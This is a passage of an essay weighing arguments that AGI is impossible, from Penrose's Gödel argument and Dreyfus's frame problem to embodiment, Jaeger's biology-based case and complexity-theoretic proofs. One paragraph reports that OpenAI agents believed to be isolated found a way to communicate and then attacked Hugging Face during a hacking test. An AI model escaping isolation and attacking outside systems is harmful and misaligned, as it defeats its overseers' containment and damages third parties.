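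The logician Solomon Feferman found mistakes in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems. Penrose accepted some of the corrections but said they didn't affect his main argument. Feferman also pointed out that a formal system represents finished proofs, while mathematicians find proofs by trial and error, analogy and insight. He thought a computational model of the mind extremely implausible for other reasons, but said Penrose's argument didn't strengthen the case against one. A computer can also search by trial and error, so the way mathematicians work doesn't settle whether the mind is a machine.

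Penrose answered the suggestion that we are machines with unknowable programs by imagining robots that learn mathematics through procedures their engineers have written. The engineers would know those procedures and could tell the robots about them. But someone can know a program without knowing that its results are true. The developers of a language model, for example, have every number in it on file but can't tell from those numbers whether it will ever make a mistake in a proof.

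### Microtubules and gravity

If Penrose is right, something in the brain must violate the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Existing quantum theory doesn't explain how it could. The equation that governs an undisturbed quantum system is computable, and although measurement results are random, randomness wouldn't help anyone see that G is true. So Penrose looks for new physics at the point where a quantum system in a superposition, a combination of several states, settles into one of them.

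He proposes that gravity causes this change. A superposition of two arrangements of matter would last for about

t ≈ ħ/E

Here ħ is a constant of quantum physics, about 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds, and E measures the difference between the gravitational fields of the two arrangements. A larger difference makes the superposition end sooner. By this formula, a superposition lasting a fortieth of a second would need an E of about 4 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules. Penrose's argument about mathematics requires his further proposal that the outcome is neither random nor computable.

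Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested where in the brain this could happen. Microtubules are hollow protein tubes, about 25 millionths of a millimetre wide, that help cells keep their shape and transport material. Hameroff and Penrose propose that the proteins in many microtubules enter a joint superposition, that gravity causes this superposition to end, and that its ending influences how neurons fire. Liver cells have microtubules too, so Hameroff and Penrose also have to explain what is special about those in neurons.

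In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule could survive for about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds in warm tissue, where surrounding particles constantly disturb it. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire, ten billion times longer. Hameroff and two colleagues replied that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. They estimated between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds, which is still too short, but longer if ordered water around the tubes provided extra shielding.

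Some later experiments are consistent with part of the proposal. In 2024 a team led by Michael Wiest at Wellesley College found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Another team reported that networks of light-absorbing molecules in microtubules can emit ultraviolet light collectively, which is a quantum effect. Wiest argued in 2025 that the evidence as a whole supports a quantum theory of consciousness. But the rat experiment suggests only that microtubules affect anaesthesia, and they might do so for ordinary chemical reasons. The light experiment didn't show that microtubules process information.

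In 2020, Sandro Donadi and colleagues tested the idea that gravity ends superpositions. The simplest version of the theory predicts that matter gives off faint radiation as superpositions end. The team placed a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays, and found too little radiation for that version to be right. Penrose's preferred version doesn't predict the radiation, so the experiment doesn't rule it out.

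None of these experiments tests whether the process is non-computable, and it is hard to see how observing behaviour alone could. A computer program could reproduce any finite record of what a microtubule does by storing that record. To show that the process is non-computable, physicists would need independent evidence for a theory whose equations no computer can solve.

### The machine proofs of 2026

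Machines have become much better at mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model received roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a commercial product.

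Many of the proofs are also available in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have such a proof. The rest still need to be checked by people or in Lean. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

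OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

A successful check in Lean is strong evidence that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to confirm that the formal version matches the written one. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably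 contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with the company's model Claude, which he said had far outpaced him near the end. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within about a day. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it.

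These results are strong evidence that no practical barrier keeps machines out of advanced mathematics. They don't refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people in nearly all respects and claimed only that each machine must miss something. Like G, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a claim that a particular computation never ends. Penrose's argument is compatible with a machine proving many such statements, as long as people can prove one that it can't.

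Lean is a formal system, so if it is consistent, it has a G that no person or program can prove in it. Some of the tools that checked Alpöge's proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect one. By Gödel's second theorem, those formal proofs must assume something that can't be proved in the logic the tools implement. Mathematicians trust Lean anyway, because they understand its rules and have used it widely without finding a contradiction in its logic. A language model can give the same reasons and conclude, as mathematicians do, that Lean's G is probably true. It can also make mistakes, so it isn't the consistent machine that Lucas's argument requires.

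Lucas allowed that people might one day build a mind out of valves and relays. If a complicated enough device answered its own Gödel question correctly, he would have said it was no longer a machine "within the meaning of the act". He used "machine" to mean something whose behaviour we can work out from its parts. An engineer who only wanted to build something intelligent wouldn't need it to fit that definition.

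## Does intelligence need a body, a world or a life?

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a very different reason from Lucas's for doubting that a computer could think. He expected computers to fail at everyday skills because he thought people don't exercise them by following rules. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI research to alchemy. He expanded his criticism into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

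Dreyfus found four assumptions in the AI research of the time, and argued that it could succeed only if at least one of them was true:

- The brain processes information with something like on/off switches.
- The mind applies formal rules to pieces of information.
- Somebody could express all knowledge in formal rules, whether or not the mind uses them.
- The world consists of separate facts, and symbols can represent each of them separately.

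He complained that researchers treated these assumptions as axioms when they were only hypotheses. By the early 1970s, few researchers still believed that the brain works by on/off switches. The assumption about knowledge was harder to refute, because a programmer doesn't need to know how people do something to write rules that give the same results.

Dreyfus's main evidence against it was skill. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, but an experienced driver does it by feel, a little earlier or later on a hill or with a heavy load, and often can't give a rule for it. Dreyfus thought such skills depend on a background of habits, bodily experience and culture, which lets us notice what matters in a situation. He didn't think anyone could turn this background into rules, because each rule would need further rules for when to apply it. For example, "Open the window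 if the room is stuffy" is bad advice if rain is blowing in, if a baby is asleep and the road outside is noisy, and in countless other cases nobody would think to list.

Dreyfus was right that AI would progress more slowly than its leaders promised. Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, which was thirty years too early. Dreyfus himself lost a game to a program called Mac Hack, but chess is a poor test of his argument because its rules determine in advance everything that can matter.

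### Moving a cup

Suppose a rule-based robot moves a cup from a table to a shelf. Its program includes a rule that after this action the cup is on the shelf. The rule implies nothing about the lamp, the door or the colour of the cup, so the robot can't deduce from it that moving the cup left the lamp on.

The programmer could add a rule for each fact that an action leaves unchanged. But if the robot has 30 possible actions and keeps track of 200 facts, there are 6,000 combinations of an action and a fact. If each action changes five facts, 150 rules cover the changes, and another 5,850 are needed for the facts that stay the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969.

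The computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a neat solution in 1991. The programmer writes one rule for each fact, in this form:

fact true afterwards = (action makes it true) or (fact true before, and action doesn't make it false)

The lamp is on after an action if the action switches it on, or if it was on already and the action doesn't switch it off. Moving a cup does neither, so the lamp stays as it was. The robot now needs 200 rules instead of 6,000, and it no longer needs a list of what stays the same.

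This works as long as the programmer knows everything that each action can affect. If there is tea in the cup, the tea moves too. If the cup was holding down a sheet of paper beside an open window, the paper may blow away. A robot that checked every possible side effect before acting would never act. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that had to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The bomb went off while the robot was still outside the room, listing the things it could ignore. Philosophers often use "frame problem" for the wider question of how a system finds what is relevant without examining everything.

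The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks this wider problem has no general algorithmic solution. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that a program searching for the relevant facts first needs to know where to search. Deciding where to search is another question of relevance, which calls for another search, and so on without end. But he also points out that a bacterium copes, because it has evolved mechanisms for telling food from poison. If so, the bacterium avoids the regress without reasoning, because natural selection has already settled which chemicals it responds to. Training might do something similar for a machine. Jaeger would answer that nothing matters to the machine, but that objection concerns its aims rather than its ability to notice the paper.

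### What learning changed

Dreyfus was largely right about programs whose makers wrote the rules by hand. "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up," he said in 2007. Developers of neural networks let training supply the background instead of trying to write it down. Networks now recognise faces and drive taxis, the kind of skill he had in mind. A network does follow exact rules, but they are for adding and multiplying numbers, not for dealing with cups and windows. So a computer may be able to acquire a skill even if nobody can write it down as rules.

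If someone asks a current language model what could go wrong when they lift a cup off a sheet of paper by an open window, it will probably say that the paper could blow away, even though nobody gave it a rule about that. But the person asking has already picked out the cup, the paper and the window, while a robot in a kitchen has to notice them among hundreds of other things.

Part of Dreyfus's critique still applies to neural networks. Any set of examples fits many different patterns, and a network may learn one that no person would have chosen. Dreyfus told a story, probably a legend, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs. It had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken in different weather from the pictures without them. He suggested that a network might generalise as people do only if it shared our needs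 and emotions and had a body like ours. Language models generalise well enough to discuss almost anything without such a body, but their mistakes are sometimes very unlike ours, as Dreyfus would have expected.

### Learning through a body

The claim that intelligence needs a body can mean that a system needs one to learn, to mean anything by its words, or to have aims of its own. In all three cases, "body" means more than hardware. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, notes that language models run on physical computers, but he calls them disembodied because they don't perceive and act continuously from one place in a lasting world shared with other embodied beings.

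Animal intelligence probably began with movement. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek, whom Jaeger quotes, describes the evolution of the nervous system as extending animals' control further and further into the world. Movement also matters within a single lifetime. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a kind of carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked around while the other rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight, although the others caught up after a few days of moving freely. The experiment shows that kittens learn this skill by moving, but not that every kind of thinking has to begin that way.

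In November 2026, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questioned whether anyone can separate "cognitive" tasks from "physical" ones. A plumber looking for a leak, for example, thinks partly by tightening a joint and checking whether the dripping stops. If Mitchell is right, AGI is harder to define, because a definition that covers only cognitive tasks has no clear boundary. A machine could get full marks on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out motor skills, and still be unable to do much of what a plumber works out on the job. But Mitchell's doubt doesn't show that a machine couldn't do both kinds of task.

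Chen and colleagues think people demand a body only of AI, and that this is a prejudice. In a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous, they argue that we would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and that we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

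Two of the commenters thought this argument changes the subject. Will Conner objected that although the alien and the brain seem intelligent, Chen and colleagues set out to show that language models have general intelligence, which may require more. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks people can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien could be brilliant and still not meet the definition. Conner also thought it wrong to compare Hawking to a brain in a vat, since Hawking had a living body and acted through it with the help of technology.

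The examples also concern keeping intelligence rather than acquiring it. Hawking grew up able to walk and write, and became ill as a student. The brain in the vat presumably once had a body, and the alien may have one that we can't see. Being able to imagine such minds easily is weak evidence, because people have always found it easy to believe in ghosts, as Shanahan more or less observes. Better evidence comes from children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles. Some never crawl or walk, but they generally develop normal intelligence. So a child can learn to think without moving around much, though these children still see, hear and touch, and other people carry them about.

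Robots offer another test, because engineers can give a body to a model that has already learned from text. *From text to motion* describes Alter3, a humanoid robot that its developers connected to GPT-4. When asked to pretend to take a selfie, GPT-4 breaks the action into ten steps, including a beaming smile, and turns them into code that moves the robot. Alter3 can also imitate animals and ghosts. The developers didn't train GPT-4 further for any of this, so it must have learned a good deal about how bodies move from text. But a mime only has to look right, so Alter3 doesn't have to hold a phone or keep from dropping it.

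Physical Intelligence, an American company, tried something harder, and in April 2025 it reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. The company had trained the model on recordings of robots in about 100 other homes, along with pictures and text from the internet. No programmer listed what would stay the same when the robot picked up a cup. The robot still made mistakes that a child wouldn't. It sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away, and it couldn't open some drawers with unfamiliar handles. This is real progress on the practical frame problem, but people do much more with their hands than tidy rooms.

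If a machine needs a body only to learn, engineers can supply cameras, touch sensors and motors. A simulated body in a simulated world might also be enough for some purposes, and *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) favours studying artificial minds in possible worlds as well as the actual one. In *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, McNulty (2026) reports that neuroscientists in a team led from the University of Southern California recommend giving AI a sense of embodiment, which they argue would make it safer and better at reasoning. Their recommendation assumes that engineers could do this.

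### Words and what they stand for

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every word is defined only by more words. He proposed connecting some symbols to things through the senses, so that the rest could get their meaning from those. Harnad raised this symbol grounding problem about rule-based AI, but *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* holds that it affects most neural networks too.

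Cameras and motors would meet much of Harnad's requirement. They wouldn't satisfy Searle, who thought a camera only supplies more symbols, and they wouldn't satisfy some people in the embodied tradition. *The experiential basis of concepts* argues that even our most abstract concepts rest on bodily experience, emotion and life with other people, and would be empty without them. The evidence comes from how people form concepts, so it can't rule out other ways of forming them. People blind from birth, for instance, understand the difference between "peek" and "stare" much as sighted people do. They have bodies, but they lack the experience these words describe.

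Language models are an extreme version of the same case. *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, accepts that models have no connection through senses and movement to the things they write about, but suggests that very large amounts of language contain regularities that partly make up for this. *The body in language, the language beyond the body* adds that having no body is in some ways an advantage, because a model can learn far faster from text than from acting in the world. Both suggestions are plausible, but people with bodies wrote the text. A model's success therefore shows that a learner can do without a body once others have written down what they learned with theirs.

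Birhane and McGann (2024) doubt that models have learned language at all. They belong to the enactive tradition, which treats thinking as something a living being does in dealing with its surroundings. They argue that people who credit models with a command of language assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it, whereas speaking is an activity that people keep changing as they take part in it. This is a good objection to the claim that a model contains the whole of English, but we say that people speak English even though no person knows all of it.

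The cognitive scientist Tom Froese, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, has spent his career in the enactive tradition and used to reject the idea of disembodied minds. *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, which he co-wrote with Durt and Fuchs in 2023, opposed attributing understanding to language models. He has since been reconsidering his position, and writes in *Sense-Making Reconsidered* that models have in practice largely overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge. Enactive theorists had long held that such competence requires "sense-making", the meaningful perspective of a living being. Froese thinks they must now accept either that language models make sense of things without a living body, or that competence with language doesn't require sense-making.

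Froese chooses to treat language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body. He thinks that separating competence from sense-making would undermine the enactive claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience. That seems too pessimistic. Human thought could depend on lived experience even if machines reach similar results in another way, just as birds need to flap their wings even though jets fly without flapping. Whichever option is better, Froese now grants that models do something his tradition had thought impossible for them. The conference he chairs took up the question in November 2026, under the theme "From Embodied AI to LLMs and Back", according to OIST's *ECogS 2026*.

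### Living things and their aims

Jaeger goes further than most critics. He thinks that only living things have goals of their own, and that a computer can only imitate agency, so he would like to rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals.
2. A system has goals of its own only if it makes and maintains itself, because its basic goal is then to keep existing.
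3. Living things make and maintain themselves. Computers and the programs that run on them do not.
4. So no program of the present kind can have general intelligence.

A cell illustrates what Jaeger means by making oneself. Its genes specify the enzymes that read the genes. Those enzymes work only if they fold into the right shape, which depends on the chemistry inside the cell. The cell maintains that chemistry by controlling what passes through its membrane, which it builds with the help of its enzymes. Each part helps to produce the others, and if the process stops, the cell dies. A computer program doesn't build the chips it runs on, and it works just as well if someone erases it and reloads it a year later. Jaeger thinks putting the program in a robot changes nothing, since people still design the sensors and motors and decide what the robot is for.

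Jaeger doesn't deny that a computer could simulate a self-making system, and researchers have simulated simple ones since the work of the mathematician John von Neumann. But a simulated cell doesn't keep itself alive, much as Searle's simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Jaeger also argues that such a simulation would always be incomplete, using mathematical arguments that go back to the biologist Robert Rosen.

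The biology in Jaeger's third step is sound. The second step is harder to accept, because people have many goals that have little to do with staying alive, such as proving a theorem or climbing a dangerous mountain. We get these goals from upbringing, education and other people, and still call them our own. Jaeger could say that they are ours because we can die. But a developer could put a robot's existence at risk by deleting every backup of its program, and it's hard to see how this would make the robot better at anything.

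Jaeger also predicts that, in practice, algorithms can't compete with us where a task is ambiguous or nobody has defined the problem, because everything a program receives is already in a definite format. But a picture from a camera can have a definite format and still leave it unclear what to do, and so can the signals from our own eyes. An organism grows its eyes and a robot gets its camera from an engineer, but that difference doesn't make the robot's problem any better defined.

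Events in July 2026 also make it harder to treat AI agents as passive tools. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company believed were isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (2026) cites this as an example of models doing things nobody told them to do. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time, so Jaeger can reply that their aims still came from the test. If he is right, a system can choose harmful steps that no one foresaw without having goals "of its own" in his sense.

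*The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) makes a similar argument about consciousness, that it is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. But the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that consciousness requires biology, told Nautilus that AI agents can be "cognitively extraordinary" without having an inner life.

Jaeger wants hardware that the system makes for itself, out of materials far more adaptable than anything engineers have now, and no number of extra sensors would satisfy him. Such a system might still be an artefact, and he predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Ruling out every artefact would take a stricter requirement, under which a system's goals are its own only if nobody designed it to have them. A living cell that scientists had built from simple chemicals would fail that requirement too, even if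 it fed, grew and divided like any other cell.

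## Do complexity and intractability put AGI out of reach?

Jaeger doubts that a machine of the present kind could have goals of its own, while two other arguments concern the program it would run. Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody could obtain the mathematics needed to write such a program. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that learning such a program from examples of human behaviour would take impossibly long. Both groups present their conclusions as mathematical results rather than forecasts, so the conclusions must follow from the mathematics.

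### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith made their case in a book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, with a second edition in 2025, and restated it in their paper of October 2026. In outline:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. A computer can do only what a mathematical model describes.
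4. So no computer will ever have human intelligence.

They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour follows explicit equations. USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a Swiss university's report on a seminar about the book, gives the motion of the planets and a combustion engine as examples of logic systems. The climate, the stock market and living organisms are complex. In a complex system, how the parts affect one another depends on the context, and the range of possible states keeps changing.

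Partial models of such systems exist. Weather forecasts are detailed and reliable for a few days, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models get grammar mostly right, but they think intelligence needs the whole system, because even a partial disturbance of the brain, such as intoxication, impairs it. This is weak evidence that a simpler system could not be intelligent. A car may not move if a part is missing, but a bicycle works well with far fewer parts.

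### A gamble with two averages

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible cases. For example, over a long enough period, a molecule in an undisturbed bottle of water spends the same amount of time in each equal-sized part of the bottle. A snapshot of all the molecules shows the same even spread.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is

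(1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05

which suggests that players gain 5 per cent a round. But someone who wins as often as they lose multiplies their wealth, per round, by

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

and so loses about 5 per cent. Two rounds are enough to see how both can be true. A player who starts with £100 has four equally likely results:

| First round | Second round | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Win | £225 |
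| Win | Lose | £90 |
| Lose | Win | £90 |
| Lose | Lose | £36 |

The average is £110.25, although three of the four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous fortunes pull the average up to about £13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 pence, and only about 14 per cent of players are ahead.

The gamble is easy to model even though its two averages differ. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can estimate the two factors and the chance of each, then calculate both averages. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simpler than real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. In that case, the lack of patterns, not the lack of ergodicity, would make a system impossible to model, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to show separately that human behaviour lacks the patterns a machine would need.

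### From averages to machine learning

Developers train a model by adjusting it until it makes small errors on a set of examples. The average error is

(1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here n is the number of examples, f is the model, x<sub>i</sub> is the input in the i-th example, y<sub>i</sub> is the right answer for it, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the model's answer and the right one. But developers want a small average error on cases the model has not seen. Statistical learning theory can guarantee this under certain conditions, one of which is that the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples.

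Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails for human intelligence. In their view, people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will differ from any sample of the past, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later. The problem is real, since a program that learned to diagnose lung disease from records made before 2020 would have had no examples of covid-19.

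A process can be non-ergodic without its distribution changing over time. Suppose someone draws one of two coins at random and keeps tossing it. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The average over both coins is 50 per cent heads, but the share of heads in any single run approaches either 90 or 10 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. After about twenty tosses, a learner will almost certainly know which coin it is and can predict later tosses as well as anyone could.

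A model can still work after the distribution changes, even though nothing guarantees that it will. Much of the world stays the same from one year to the next, and the model can rely on those parts. It can also keep learning, much as forecasters correct a weather model with new measurements every day. Landgrebe and Smith infer that such a model cannot work from the fact that nobody can guarantee it will, but nothing in learning theory supports that inference.

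They also make the testable prediction that machines will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes.) Taken literally, this is false, because almost any long sentence is new and language models answer new sentences all the time. Nanda and colleagues' small network correctly added nearly all the pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. The prediction is more plausible for situations of a wholly new kind, but somebody has to specify before the test what counts as a new kind.

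In the new edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith add the argument that nobody could ever provide training data for practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how behind most of what people do. Tidying robots from the company Physical Intelligence learned partly from recordings made in about 100 homes, so some data of this kind exists, though far less than a child gets from handling things every day.

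### What "cannot" means

Rapaport thinks the claim that complex systems "cannot" be modelled could mean either that nobody knows a mathematical method for modelling them or that no such method could exist. An impossibility claim needs the second, stronger meaning, but he finds most of the book's evidence supports only the first. Its authors write, for instance, that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model".

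They try to rule out future discoveries by arguing that modelling complex systems would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. They say the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought this impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. People who lived before calculus could not have imagined it either.

He contrasts the argument with Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. The proof can be put in a few steps:

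1. Suppose that there is a program, H, that always answers this question correctly.
2. Write another program, D, that uses H to find out whether D itself will finish, and then does the opposite.
3. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever. If it is no, D stops at once.
4. H's answer is wrong either way, so there is no such program as H.

This proof covers every program anyone will ever write, including those that use mathematics nobody has thought of yet. Rapaport points out that the book has no comparable proof. The book compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but the laws of thermodynamics rule out every possible design for one. Those laws make the detailed behaviour of many systems hard to predict, but none of them implies that a computer can't behave intelligently.

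### How good a model has to be

Rapaport's other main reply is that AGI needs only to produce the same kind of results as the brain, by whatever method, and doesn't need a perfect model of it. A partial model may even be better than a complete one. A hot-air balloon pilot who tried to track every molecule of gas would be too busy to fly. Most of us drive without proof that we will be safe, so it seems unreasonable to demand the same proof for a self-driving car.

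Landgrebe and Smith replied to Rapaport in 2024 that their argument does not depend on perfection, because the difficulty arises at every level of exactness. They gave the example of a parrot that is looking for food and gets past a new kind of obstacle without trial and error. Nobody can explain how the parrot does this, they argued, so nobody knows how to reproduce the ability even roughly. Rapaport had also asked what turbulence has to do with thinking. They answered that the brain's blood supply is full of turbulence and that its electrical activity has some of the same characteristics.

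This answer clears up a misunderstanding, but it makes the argument depend even more on what people don't yet know. Not knowing how a parrot solves a problem is a reason to expect slow progress, which is the weaker sense of "cannot". Turbulence in blood flow is a difficulty for someone who wants to simulate a particular brain in detail, but a machine with no blood doesn't have to simulate it. Engineers also use approximate models and wind tunnel tests to design aircraft that fly safely through turbulent air.

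### Brains have only the past to learn from

The argument about training and future cases applies to any learner with a finite past and a changing future, including people. If it showed that machines can't be intelligent, it would seem to show that people can't be either.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. But a person who copes with a new situation has had a lot of preparation. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the person spent a childhood learning about objects and other people. A newborn has the evolved brain but not the learning, and copes with very little.

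In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) called their book "formidable" but questioned what it means to cope with a complex world. If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models of that world, people don't cope, because according to the book there are no such models. If it means something less demanding, a machine might also cope without adequate models. Landgrebe and Smith accepted that this exposes a flaw in an argument, but said the argument was Simon's, not theirs. They hold that the brain is a complex system and doesn't work like a computer.

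Landgrebe and Smith may be right that people can't write equations for the brain, but it doesn't follow that people can't build AGI. They leave open that some program does what a brain does, and say only that people can't find it. Evolution produced the brain without equations, by keeping the variations that worked. Training is also a search, and it doesn't need equations for what the model learns. Developers have never had a theory of English that would let them write a language model by hand, but training has produced models that write English fluently.

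They could say that a trained network is still a mathematical model, and a partial one. That is true, but "model" then includes formulas with billions of numbers that no person wrote or understands, so the premise that nobody can adequately model human intelligence becomes a prediction that training will never find a good enough formula. That prediction may be correct, but only evidence about what training can do will settle it.

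### Learning to behave like a person

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that some program can do what people do. They ask how long it would take to find such a program.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect flawless examples of human behaviour in all sorts of situations and use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. A situation, s, is a string of n binary digits, and a behaviour is another string. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains those that people might show in situation s. Using only the examples, Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, small enough to fit in the available memory, for which

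P(A(s) is in B<sub>s</sub>) ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The vertical bars mean the number of behaviours in a set, so the fraction is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. The margin ε(n) can be very small, and it may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1/n<sup>d</sup> for some fixed number d. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, n is 100 and d is 2. Guessing then succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia's program has to succeed 1.01 per cent of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly either.

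According to the theorem, even this problem is intractable. A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of n. With n<sup>3</sup> steps, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps. With 2<sup>n</sup> steps, it takes about 10<sup>30</sup>, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps per second about 40,000 years. More precisely, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a tractable method for it would give us tractable methods for thousands of other problems, which mathematicians and engineers have failed to find for decades. Nearly all experts believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it.

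### The proof by reduction

To prove that a new problem is hard, computer scientists often show that a fast method for solving it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues use Perfect-vs-Chance as the known hard problem. Someone provides examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is true. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard.

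The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method that always works.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to the method, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Run the method many times, test the resulting programs on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If it does noticeably better than guessing, the promise implies that a perfect program exists. If not, almost certainly no short program beats guessing.
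5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and by Hirahara's theorem nobody can. So there is no such learning method.

The result is less strange given that finding a program from its outputs can be much harder than running it. For example, a program that encrypts messages with a secret key can be short and fast, but someone who sees only the encrypted messages may have no practical way to work out the key.

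Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one of its main abilities, such as language or reasoning. They call a system that looks human-like a "decoy" and say that careful testing will expose it. They argue that building a mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly make and combine all the parts, they would have solved the whole problem quickly. They also think it is false that AGI is inevitable, since that would require a method that will reliably find it in a realistic time.

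### Which distribution?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that this proof would also show that many tasks computers already do are intractable. If we replace "situations" with photographs and "behaviours" with labels such as "cat" and "lorry", every step of the proof remains the same. The conclusion would then be that no program could feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, although a neural network learned to do this in 2012.

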